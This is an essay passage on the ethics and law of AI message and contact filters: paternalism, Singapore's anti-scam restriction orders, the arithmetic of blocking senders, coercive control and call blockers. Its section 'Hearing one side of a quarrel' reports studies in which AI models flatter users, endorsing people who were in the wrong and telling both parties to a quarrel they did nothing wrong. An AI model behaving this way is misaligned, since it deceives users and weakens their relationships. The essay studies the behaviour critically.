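These findings are more relevant to a widower whose son sets up the filter. Adults can want privacy as much as teenagers do, and the widower has more experience protecting his. If his phone alerts his son to every message from a suitor, he may move the courtship to an app his son has never heard of. The son might learn more by asking kindly about the suitor and staying calm at the answer. No study here tested this on adults, and the law gives a son far less authority over his father than a parent has over a child.

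Comparing users of AI filters with non-users raises the same problem as in studies of parental monitoring. People may install a scam filter because a scammer has already found them, and they would then report more scams than people without one, even if the filter worked well. A fair test is easier to arrange, at least with adults. Researchers cannot ethically assign parents to forbid their children's friendships, but they could offer a filter to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing adults and compare the two halves a year later.

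Such a trial would need many people, because serious manipulation is rare. Suppose one user in 500 loses money to a romance scam each year and a filter halves that risk. Then 1,000 people would have to use the filter for a year to prevent one of them from losing money. This could be well worth it if the other 999 only saw a few needless warnings, but it would hardly be worth it if the filter blocked four honest messages a week for each of them.

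## Who may decide what another adult receives

No experiment can settle whether a son may overrule his father. Suppose the widower has seen all the warnings about the suitor, thinks they are wrong, and tells the filter to deliver the messages. If his son makes the filter block them anyway, the son is being paternalistic, because he interferes with his father's freedom without consent and for his father's own good.

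Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished two kinds of paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed, involuntary or incompetent, while hard paternalism interferes with choices that have none of these defects. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, and he doubted that it deserved to be called paternalism.

### The argument for overruling the user

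Someone who wants the filter to overrule the widower could argue as follows:

1. Manipulation undermines a person's power to choose.
2. The suitor is manipulating the widower.
3. The filter can tell that he is.
4. Blocking the suitor's messages restores the widower's power to choose.

Therefore the filter may block the messages, although the widower has asked for them.

If this argument works, the son is only a soft paternalist, because he protects his father's choice instead of replacing it. But the argument has a gap even if all four claims are true, since a gentler measure, such as delaying a payment, might restore the father's choice just as well.

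John Stuart Mill gives the classic example of justified interference in *On Liberty* (1859). An official sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill attached conditions that make the example less useful to the son. The official must have established that the bridge is unsafe. If there is only a risk, the traveller should decide whether to cross, and others may only warn him. Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents proper reflection. Ten weeks of love letters might put a man in that state, but so might an ordinary engagement, which nobody thinks officials should prevent.

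### Does manipulation undermine choice?

It does when the manipulator lies about something that matters. The widower who wants to pay a sick man's hospital bill does not want to give 2,000 to a stranger who invented the illness, just as the traveller does not want to fall into the river.

Pressure fits the example less well. The woman knows who wrote the message about her father and can see that it is a reproach. Feinberg holds that duress, like ignorance, makes a choice less voluntary, so extreme pressure could justify stepping in. But a woman who visits her father because she would otherwise feel guilty has made a fairly normal choice. Klenk and Hancock also deny that manipulation always reduces autonomy.

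Few choices are perfectly voluntary, and Feinberg requires only that a choice be voluntary enough for what is at stake. The more likely, severe or hard to undo the harm, the higher the standard. A bank transfer abroad is hard to reverse, so it needs a well-informed choice, while spending an evening reading the suitor's letters needs much less. This is a reason for a filter to leave the letters alone and concentrate on the payment.

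### A man who has heard the warning

Feinberg also allows temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. The official can hold the traveller long enough to ask whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, the official has to let him go. A bank could similarly hold the widower's payment for a day and ask whether he has ever met the suitor. But the answers may be misleading. Goh (2026), a Singaporean minister, told parliament about scammers who coached victims on what to tell bank staff (*Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*).

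The widower might honestly answer that he understands the warning and thinks it is mistaken, which could be harder to deal with than a coached answer. A traveller who is told that a bridge is broken might likewise reply that it looks fine to him. He still does not want to fall into the river, so Mill's reasoning seems to let the official keep holding him. But people often reject true warnings about cigarettes, investments and romantic partners. If a false belief were always enough to justify interference, a confident soft paternalist could do nearly everything a hard paternalist could.

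Two restrictions would prevent most of this. The mistake should concern a fact that somebody can check, and the user should already agree that he would not go ahead if the warning were true. The widower's case meets both restrictions, because his son can find out whether the hospital has such a patient and the widower does not want to pay a fraudster.

The friend's case meets neither condition. Nobody can check whether a religion is true by making a phone call. The man's relatives might call his conversion a harm, but if the religion is true, he may have made the best decision of his life.

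### How sure the filter would have to be

The son can investigate one suitor, but a filter has to make the same judgement thousands of times, mostly from text. In the earlier example of a woman's mailbox, only about one in five flagged messages was manipulative, and not all of those would have changed what she did. If half would have, fewer than one in ten blocks would protect her choices. At that rate, the official at the bridge would seize nine people who were in no danger for every one he saved.

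The filter could do much better when it can match the suitor's bank account to earlier victims' reports, because that evidence concerns a fact and comes from outside the conversation.

### What a block leaves behind

The traveller knows that somebody has grabbed him. He can ask why, look at the bridge and complain. But if the filter silently blocks the suitor, the widower sees only that the letters have stopped. He may conclude that the suitor has died in hospital, or start telephoning hospitals. The filter has removed an influence without giving him any information that would help him choose.

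So blocking restores the widower's choice only if an explanation comes with it, and then the explanation does more than the blocking to restore it. Mill permitted force because there was no time to warn the traveller. A phone can nearly always show a warning in time, but it can't make the widower believe it.

### Hiding things for the sake of knowledge

Another defense of the filter is that it helps the widower believe what is true. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, meaning interference with what a person may learn for the sake of that person's knowledge. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), with the law of evidence as his main example. American judges often keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury, partly because jurors might give them too much weight. Goldman used such rules to argue against the principle that anyone who controls the evidence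 on a question should pass on everything relevant, since people sometimes reach the truth more reliably with less evidence.

A jury is a favourable example for Goldman. Lawyers for both sides can argue about whether to exclude evidence, a judge rules, and a higher court can review the ruling. Jurors also decide someone else's fate and go home when the trial ends. When a filter hides the sister's message, nobody has argued for letting the woman see it, and she has to make a decision about her own father.

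In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people tend to overrate their own judgement and therefore turn down help that would make their beliefs more accurate. He concludes that others may sometimes interfere with a person's inquiries without consulting that person. He sets two conditions. The epistemic reasons for interfering must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. The evidence must also make it very likely that everyone affected will be epistemically better off in some respect and worse off in none.

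That second condition is stricter than it looks, because any filter that blocks messages will hide some honest ones. A woman who misses a message about her father's health knows less than she would have without the filter. An annotation meets the condition more easily because it adds information without removing any.

Changing the order in which people see things is a milder form of the same practice. In 2019, Facebook began to demote links to websites that were getting a disproportionate share of their traffic from Facebook, on the theory that these sites had succeeded by gaming its ranking. Users could still find and post the links. One can defend this as support for users' autonomy, since most people want accurate beliefs and would not choose to have junk promoted to them. The defence works well for strangers' claims about vaccines, because a filter can promote more reliable sources instead,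 but it works less well for messages from a user's sister, because no other source can take her place.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries that AI could turn soft paternalism into "soft totalitarianism". A default pension plan steers one decision, but AI could gently steer nearly all of a person's decisions towards what its designers think is good for people. Koralus would rather have AI that asks questions and leaves the judgement to the user. A filter built this way might ask the widower, "If he were lying to you, what would you expect him to do differently?" That seems worth trying, although a man in love may answer the question without becoming more suspicious.

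### Scanlon on weighing reasons

T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) contains perhaps the best argument against letting the state run such a filter. Scanlon argues that two kinds of harm can't justify a law that restricts expression:

- the harm people suffer by coming to believe something false, and
- the harm that follows when people act on what they heard merely because it convinced them that the action was worth taking.

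Scanlon's reason concerns what authority a state can have over autonomous people, by which he means people who regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. Such people can accept that the state may forbid them to do certain things, but they cannot let it decide which arguments are safe for them to hear, because they would then no longer be judging for themselves.

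Suppose a government made phones hide the friend's messages because the man might find them convincing and convert. The government would be relying on the harms that Scanlon rules out as a justification, even if it were right about the religion.

One reply is that manipulation doesn't convince people by giving them reasons, so Scanlon's principle doesn't protect it. Scanlon allowed for situations in which people can't reason properly, such as a panic in a crowded theatre. The reply works for some threats and tricks. But Gorin's manipulators, described earlier, use good reasons, and a filter that blocked their messages would block those reasons too.

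Another reply is that the principle rules out too much, and Scanlon came to agree. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he accepted that it would forbid some reasonable laws against deceptive advertising, and he gave more weight to the audience's interest in good conditions for forming beliefs. The suitor's invented illness is much like a false advertisement, so this change strengthens the case for filtering him. It gives much less support for filtering the friend, who believes what he writes.

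The 1972 article also allows for a filter that users choose themselves. Scanlon says that autonomous people may rely on someone else's judgement if they have independent reasons to think it is likely to be right, and if they weigh it against contrary evidence. A user who has seen a filter's error rates could have such reasons. But a filter that blocks messages removes the contrary evidence, so after a year she would be trusting it largely out of habit. The random sample of delivered messages suggested earlier would let her check the filter's judgement.

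### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they overrule his present wish on his own earlier instructions, which makes this very different from what the son wants to do to his father.

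British gamblers can do something similar through GAMSTOP, a national self-exclusion scheme that bars them from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They cannot cancel before that period ends. The widower could have made a comparable arrangement before he went online to meet people. For example, he could have told his bank to hold for three days any payment of more than 500 to someone he had never met, and to refuse if he later pleaded with it to drop the rule, as he predicted he would.

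Ulysses is a persuasive example because much of his situation is clear. He knows what the song does. He wants to stay alive before and after hearing it, and probably during it too. The song causes his pleading, and the ship will soon be out of earshot. The bank rule shares most of these features, but a rule about what someone may read usually lacks several of them.

### When the later self may cancel

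Suppose that in January the man tells his filter to hide everything his friend writes about religion for a year, and to ignore any request to stop. In June he asks to read the messages. Should the filter show them to him?

Derek Parfit described a harder version of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate and plans to give it to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, and that the older one cannot release her.

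The peasants would lose a great deal if she gave in, which is partly why her refusal is appealing. Nobody loses anything comparable if the man reads about religion in June. In January he wanted to keep the opinion he had then, but that seems a weak reason to stop an adult who has since become curious.

The cause of the new wish also matters. Ulysses begs because he has heard the song. If the filter has been working since January, the man has not read his friend's arguments, so they cannot have caused his request. He may have changed his mind because his mother died or because he met a priest he liked. Refusing him would hold him to an old opinion that he has reconsidered himself. If the friend has been talking to him in person, the request is more suspicious, but an honest conversation could also have led to it.

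His later gratitude would be a weak justification for the refusal, because the filter would have helped to produce it. If he never reads the arguments, he will probably hold the same views in December as he did in January and be glad that the filter spared him.

The most defensible rule is probably that users can always cancel a filter, after a delay they chose beforehand. The delay should be long enough for the pressure they feared to pass. Three days would defeat most demands for urgent payment. For a filter on reading material, there is little reason to wait more than a day or two, because someone who reads a religious pamphlet in haste can think it over afterwards.

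Longer commitments make sense when an outsider can tell that the later self is ill. People with bipolar disorder sometimes ask doctors in writing to treat them during a future manic episode even if they object at the time. A doctor can recognise a manic episode without judging whether the patient's opinions are correct, but no one can tell whether a convert is ill without judging the new beliefs.

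### Two cases about the post

American law has long treated a recipient who refuses mail differently from a government that holds it back. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), mail advertisers challenged a law on unwanted sexual material. A householder who found an advertisement sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop sending mail and to delete the address from its mailing lists. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee".

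The law left the judgement entirely to the householder. The Court accepted that someone could use it to stop a catalogue of dry goods, since no official would review whether the contents were provocative. A filter that follows its user's wishes needs no further justification, so the mother doesn't have to prove that her former spouse's insults are manipulative before she hides them.

The same law let parents stop such mail for children under 19 who lived with them. Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but noted that the Court had not decided whether the older children might have a right to receive it.

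*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a law that required the Post Office to hold mail from abroad that the government judged to be communist political propaganda. The Post Office sent the addressee a card and delivered the mail only if the addressee asked for it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that people would hesitate to request such material in writing, especially people in sensitive jobs, such as teachers without tenure.

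The Post Office quarantined Lamont's magazine, holding it until he returned a card to request it. The Court found even that burden unconstitutional. A state that quarantined political or religious messages on people's phones, and released them on request, would face the same objection, and the objection would be stronger because the system would automatically record who had asked for what. The First Amendment binds only the government, so the decision does not cover a spam folder that Google runs on its own initiative.

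### Capacity to decide about contact in England

Courts in England and Wales can stop an adult from seeing someone, but they usually must first find that the adult lacks the mental capacity to make that decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that they lack it. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. The Court of Protection may then decide about contact in that person's best interests, and can forbid a named person to contact them.

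In *LBX v K* (2013), Mrs Justice Theis listed what a person has to understand to decide about contact with other people, including who they are, what kind of contact is possible, and its good and bad sides. In *Re A* (2019), Mr Justice Cobb treated the use of the internet and social media as a separate decision. His list for that decision includes the fact that people online may lie about who they are.

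The widower could pass that test easily. He knows that people lie online. He just doesn't think that this one does.

*PC v City of York Council* (2013) shows how far the law lets adults act on such beliefs. A woman with a learning disability had married a man who was in prison for serious sexual offences, and she did not believe that he was guilty. A judge found that she lacked the capacity to decide whether to live with him after his release. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the evidence had not established that her disability was the reason she could not weigh the risk. Many people without a disability stand by a convicted spouse. On this approach, a healthy widower may refuse to believe his son, even if his son is right.

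The courts have another power that doesn't depend on mental impairment. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a son in his fifties lived with his elderly parents. The local authority said he bullied them, controlled who could visit, and pressed his father to sign over the house. The Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who have capacity when coercion or undue influence has taken away their freedom to choose. The orders restrained the son and left the parents free to decide what they wanted. This is the clearest legal example of the idea that blocking an influence restores choice.

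In *Southend-on-Sea v Meyers* (2019), a judge restricted the person he was protecting. Mr Meyers, a blind man of 97, wanted to live at home with his son in conditions that endangered his life. Mr Justice Hayden accepted that Mr Meyers had mental capacity but found that the son's influence had overwhelmed his father's judgement, and kept them from living together. The judge had detailed evidence about both men, which no filter has when it screens a message.

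### Guardians who bar visitors

In the United States, a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't make certain decisions. Some guardians have used their authority to keep relatives away. After the actor Peter Falk died, his daughter Catherine said that his wife, who had been his conservator, had kept her from seeing him. Catherine campaigned for laws to protect visits, and several states have passed them.

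A model statute from 2017, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, sets out unusually exact limits. It covers visits, calls, personal mail and electronic messages, including social media. A guardian may restrict them if a court has specifically authorised it or a protective order is in force. Otherwise the guardian needs good cause to believe that contact with a specified person risks significant physical, psychological or financial harm, and can act alone only for a short time:

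- up to seven business days if the person is a relative or already had a social relationship with the adult, and
- up to 60 days if not.

The guardian must persuade a court in order to restrict contact any longer. Maine and Washington are among the states that have adopted the act. Its drafters evidently thought that cutting off a sister by mistake is much worse than cutting off a stranger, and the calculations about mistaken blocks support that view. The act protects people whom a court has already found unable to decide some things for themselves, so it would be strange for a filter to give a competent adult less protection against losing touch with a sister.

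### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore has gone further than most countries in overruling competent adults who believe a scammer. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, a minister's speech introducing the law, Sun (2025) said that victims had made the transfer themselves in 86% of the scams reported from January to September 2024. One 64-year-old woman sent about S$400,000 over roughly two years to a man who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. Her family and the police told her that he was a fraud, but she kept paying, and the police had no power to stop her.

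Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 has allowed the police to issue restriction orders since 1 July 2025. The Act sets two conditions, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Issue of restriction orders*. An officer must have reason to believe that a scam victim will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money for a scammer, or borrow money for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the victim, given how long the police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the police use an order only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed.

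An order goes by default to Singapore's seven largest retail banks and stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can ask the police for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal.

The police have rarely used this power. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reported two orders by 20 August 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reported 12 by 15 February 2026. *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) still cited that figure in September. During the debate on the act, Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, which would have meant 37 to 75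 by mid-February.

The shortfall could mean that the police usually persuade people first, or that they seldom find the victims in time. There are many potential cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) records 373 love scams in the first half of 2026, with an average loss of S$22,709.

Three of the 12 orders had ended by February. The police lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and the other two ran for the full 180 days. So there is little evidence yet that a pause changes people's minds, and the ministry did not report whether the people under those two orders then paid.

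An order is also a heavy burden. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. Members of parliament had suggested milder restrictions that would let regular bill payments go through. The banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and the ministry decided not to make it a priority.

### Soft paternalism with a time limit

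Singapore's act is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism. It applies to people who are mistaken about a fact, the police must investigate that fact first, and the victims themselves would want to avoid the harm. But Feinberg allowed a temporary hold to find out whether a choice was voluntary, whereas the Singapore police have already concluded that the victim is wrong and use the hold to convince them.

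The 180-day limit is harder to explain on Feinberg's terms. If deception justifies the order on day 180, it should justify one on day 181, because the widower is still deceived. Sun's practical reason was that the police don't have the resources to look after victims indefinitely. She also said that responsibility must lie with a person who still wants to pay when the order lapses. The law then treats the wish to pay as a choice, even though the belief behind it has not changed. That is inconsistent but sensible, since without a limit the police could control someone's bank account for life over a disagreement.

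Lim (2025), an opposition member who supported the bill on balance, doubted in his speech *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?* that the police can always recognise a scam in advance. In an example close to the widower's case, he asked whether a request to a lover for help with hospital expenses is "a scam, or a cry for help, or something in between". The government partly conceded the point for people who know each other in real life. Sun said the police would need "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offence in those cases.

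Lim proposed letting people name a trusted friend or relative who, in place of the police, could freeze their transactions, or letting them opt out of the scheme in advance. The government left the decision to the police, who may choose not to freeze transactions if the victim agrees to let a sibling monitor the payments through a joint account. It did not add an opt-out, and Sun responded to a similar request by noting that orders are time-limited and used only as a last resort.

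An advance opt-out would let a person refuse the filter's restraint before it applied to him. If he makes that choice with a clear head, it deserves the same respect as a request for restraint. The danger is that the suitor would tell the widower to opt out immediately. Parliament could have dealt with this by making an opt-out take effect only after about six months.

Under this act, the police restrict the widower's money but not his mail. The suitor can keep writing, and the widower can read every word, reply, and weigh the suitor's reasons against what the police have told him. Scanlon's argument therefore hardly applies to the act. Someone can protect the widower's savings without deciding what he may read.

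Singapore's newer law comes closer to filtering. Parliament passed it on 9 September 2026, according to *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (David Sun, 2026). Goh said the law allows a computer program, including one that uses AI, to issue official directions against scam content online, and the head of the agency that runs the program is responsible for them. To reassure members about accuracy, Goh said that the police had received six requests for reconsideration after more than 70,000 website-blocking directions in 2026. That number is low, but it includes only requests from people who knew about a block and chose to challenge it.

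Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), the police can also order a provider to stop the suitor's phone line or online account from communicating with specified people for up to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. They need only suspect that someone has used or will use the account for a scam-related offence. They don't have to show that the widower has refused to listen or needs protection from his own decisions, because the official purpose is to prevent a crime by the sender. The order affects the widower more than a restriction order would, because it stops the letters.

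## Blocking a person instead of a message

When the Singapore police cut off a suitor's phone line, they also stop everything he would have written later. Losing those messages does little harm in his case, but most senders write both harmful and harmless messages. Suppose the sister writes something cruel on Tuesday night and apologizes on Wednesday morning. A message filter can hide the cruel message and deliver the apology, but a contact filter that blocks her over the cruel message also hides the apology before anyone has read it.

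Blocking a person also blocks their practical messages, such as a former spouse's messages about the children's pick-up times. In Care Opinion's *Telephone medical appointments*, a patient describes missing several calls from the doctor before realising that a new call blocker was rejecting all withheld numbers, including the surgery's.

### How bad a sender has to be

The earlier formula for blocking a message also extends to blocking a sender. Let *m* be the share of a sender's future messages that will be manipulative. As before, *L* is the harm from losing an honest message and *H* the harm from reading a manipulative one. If the only alternative were to deliver everything, cutting off the sender would be worthwhile when *m* is above *L*/(*L* + *H*).

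But a filter can also block messages one at a time. Suppose it catches 95% of manipulative messages and wrongly blocks 2% of honest ones. Cutting off the sender then prevents only the remaining 5% of the manipulative messages and costs the user the remaining 98% of the honest ones. It is worthwhile only if

0.05*mH* > 0.98(1 − *m*)*L*

If losing an honest message is as bad as reading a manipulative one, blocking a sender is justified only when more than 95% of their messages are manipulative. If losing an honest message from the sister is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.7%, so the filter should almost never cut her off.

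Suppose each of a suitor's manipulative messages does 50 times as much harm as losing an honest one. Blocking him then does less harm than filtering his messages one by one if more than 28% of them are manipulative. That threshold falls to about 4% if the filter misses half of the manipulative messages because each looks harmless by itself. Blocking a person therefore makes most sense when the harm is large and hard to see in single messages.

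### How mistakes add up against one sender

A filter has to estimate *m* from the messages it has flagged. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, its errors are independent, and it blocks a sender after one flag. A cousin who sends 50 honest messages a year then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting through the year without a flag, and about a 64% chance of being blocked.

With the same error rate, message filtering would block one of the cousin's messages a year on average. Contact filtering would block about 19, because it also blocks everything he writes after the filter's first mistake.

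The woman in the earlier mailbox example received 9,000 messages a year from people she knows. If 180 honest people each sent her 50 of those messages, the one-flag rule would cut off about 114 of those people within a year.

A more lenient filter could require several flags or let old ones expire. The table shows the chance that it cuts off an honest sender who writes 50 times a year.

| Rule for cutting off a sender | Within one year | Within five years |
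|---|---|---|
| One flag | 64% | 99% |
| Two flags | 26% | 96% |
| Three flags | 8% | 88% |
| Three flags, count reset every year | 8% | 34% |
| Three flags, count reset after every ten messages | 0.4% | 2% |

Requiring three flags looks fairly safe over one year, but if flags never expire, the filter will probably cut off the cousin within five years. Frequent resets of the count protect him much better.

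This leniency gives little help to a sender who manipulates in every message. If the filter catches 95% of manipulative messages, it will block such a sender after about three messages instead of one, and it can still block or label the two extra messages as they arrive. A more patient manipulator benefits more because flags expire. Someone who sends nine pleasant messages for every manipulative one would rarely collect three flags in ten messages.

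The assumption of independent errors is weak, because a filter that misclassifies someone's style once will probably do so again. Suppose the filter flags 1% of messages from the nine in ten honest senders who write mildly, and 11% from the one in ten who write bluntly. The average is still 2%. Under the three-flag rule without expiry, the filter cuts off 1.4% of the mild senders in a year and 92% of the blunt ones. Even if it resets the count after every ten messages, it cuts off 37% of the blunt ones. Real errors may well fall repeatedly on the same senders like this, since detectors tend to classify rudeness as manipulation.

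The user can often fix this, even though more counting won't. If the filter shows the woman the three flagged messages before it acts, she may recognise an uncle who has always written like that.

### Hearing one side of a quarrel

A user's judgement is less reliable when an AI assistant has helped form it. Suppose a woman describes her sister's behaviour to an assistant and asks whether to block her. The assistant has only the woman's account of the quarrel, and AI models tend towards sycophancy, meaning they agree with or flatter the user too much.

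Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how such conversations affect people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

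The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of chat with an AI that did one or the other.

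The endorsing replies made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour. They reduced willingness to repair the relationship by about 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and about 10% in the real ones, compared with the critical replies. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these judgements. The first version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants, and the third had consistent results.

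The effect may have occurred because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. An assistant that never asks how the sister sees things is unlikely to prompt the woman to wonder about it.

The effect was smallest in the real conflicts, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from the critical AI persuading people to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which might explain why the two conditions did not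 differ.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent just as much time with other people. The trial therefore gives little evidence that flattery alone makes people withdraw. An assistant that can also block contacts is riskier, because a block made during one evening's anger can last long after the anger has passed.

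One way to check an assistant for bias is to tell it both sides of a quarrel separately. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 pairs of stories from the *ELEPHANT* benchmark (2025). In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself. DeepSeek's model contradicted itself in 43% of pairs in its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. On other measures, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic. A company building a filter should therefore test the version users will get.

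If the mother and her former spouse each consulted a model like this, it could tell both they were in the right. If they then blocked each other, they couldn't arrange who would collect the children.

It may help to describe the quarrel in the third person. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave three models 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has become unusually cold. The models built on the teller's interpretation in 36% of answers to first-person accounts and 19% of answers to third-person ones. But only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open, even though the evidence couldn't settle it. The study is small and used answers from March 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

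The sister's messages would be better evidence than any description of them. But once the filter blocks her as a contact, it has no new messages to show the woman. It could still be blocking the sister in December because of what the woman said about her in March.

### Protection and isolation

Abusers also cut people off from their contacts. Evan Stark coined the term "coercive control" in 2007 for a pattern of behaviour through which an abuser takes over someone's life. *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* describes isolation as one of the tactics that make victims more dependent on the abuser.

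*Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* describes how abusive partners isolated the men in the study by controlling whom they could contact, trying to "poison" their relationships with relatives and friends, and harassing those people until they stayed away. The men lost people who might have helped them escape, which reinforced the idea that they could rely only on their partner. In *The lived experience of intimate partner violence among first-generation latino immigrants*, eleven participants described similar isolation, which increased their dependence and left them fewer chances to seek help.

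A contact filter could do much of this without the user noticing. A controlling husband could set his wife's filter to hide her sister's messages, and she might believe her sister had stopped writing.

Several signs help to distinguish protection from isolation:

- **Who wanted the block.** A block is more likely to be protective if the user asked for it, knows about it and can lift it without anyone finding out.
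- **Who is missing.** It is suspicious if the blocked people are the ones who would help the user leave, lend them money or tell them that something is wrong.
- **The reason.** "He threatened you on 3 May" is something the user can check, while "your family has never cared about you" is the sort of thing an abuser says.
- **What else is going on.** *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself* lists isolation alongside economic manipulation, stalking and control through technology. A partner who blocks the user's friends and also reads the user's messages or holds the bank card is a greater worry than one who only suggests blocking a scammer.

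The number of blocked contacts is a weaker sign. A woman who leaves a violent husband may have good reason to block his whole family and half their friends. The ability to lift a block is more informative, but it can also mislead, because a frightened person may say that the block was their own idea.

A filter can also isolate someone without anyone intending it. The woman might block her sister in March, then a cousin who took the sister's side, then an aunt, and each block may look reasonable when she makes it. By the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The assistant could become such a user's main adviser on whether to block the next relative. As a simple precaution, the filter could show users everyone they have already blocked before it adds another person.

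### When cutting contact is the protection

Some people need a contact block because it stops everything the blocked person sends. According to *Coercive Control and Mother–Child Relationships*, coercive control often continues or gets worse after separation, and the risk of homicide is highest immediately after the victim leaves. Since April 2023, the UK offence of controlling or coercive behaviour has covered conduct after a relationship ends.

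Message filtering is a poor defence against a stalker. "Happy birthday, I like the new curtains" contains no insult, threat or demand, but it tells the woman he is stalking that he has been outside her house. Every message from him does harm, so *m* is close to 1 and, by the formula, blocking him is the better choice. The calculations about accumulated errors don't apply, because she chose whom to block and the filter only carries out her decision. She may have no use for his apologies, since an apology can be a way of restarting contact.

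People whom scammers target repeatedly sometimes need the same kind of protection. Much of the evidence comes from British trials of trueCall, a device that screens calls to a landline. At its strictest setting, it connects only calls from a list of trusted numbers.

National Trading Standards' *Call Blocking 2019* (2021) reports on 1,084 of these devices. Over six months they received 283,700 calls, including 99,194 scam and nuisance calls, of which they blocked 98,701 (99.5%). When applying, 228 people had reported losing money to such calls. None of the 529 users surveyed three months after installation had lost any since. One 92-year-old user who had been scammed before said his callers befriended him and "all of a sudden I'm getting my card out on the phone".

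Call blockers have an easier task than a filter for personal messages because unwanted calls are more common. The Scottish Government's *Effectiveness of actions to reduce harm from nuisance calls in Scotland* found that vulnerable trueCall users there received about 32 nuisance calls and 46 other calls every four weeks in the first half of 2017. The base rate of nuisance calls was therefore 41%, compared with 0.5% for unwanted messages in the invented mailbox.

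National Trading Standards uses 91% instead of 99.5% for scam calls when it estimates savings, because scam calls are harder to block than nuisance calls. It also doesn't report how many wanted calls the devices blocked by mistake. These could include calls from a hospital using an unfamiliar number, and the user might never find out about them.

Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Call Blockers on User Well-Being*, surveyed 181 people when they applied for a call blocker and again three months after installation. Their average well-being score rose from 21 to 26, slightly above the UK average of 25.2. The share who worried about losing money to scam calls fell from 77% to 17%. Their average rating of how close they felt to other people rose from 3.43 to 4.02 out of 5, whereas one would expect it to fall if the devices had isolated them.

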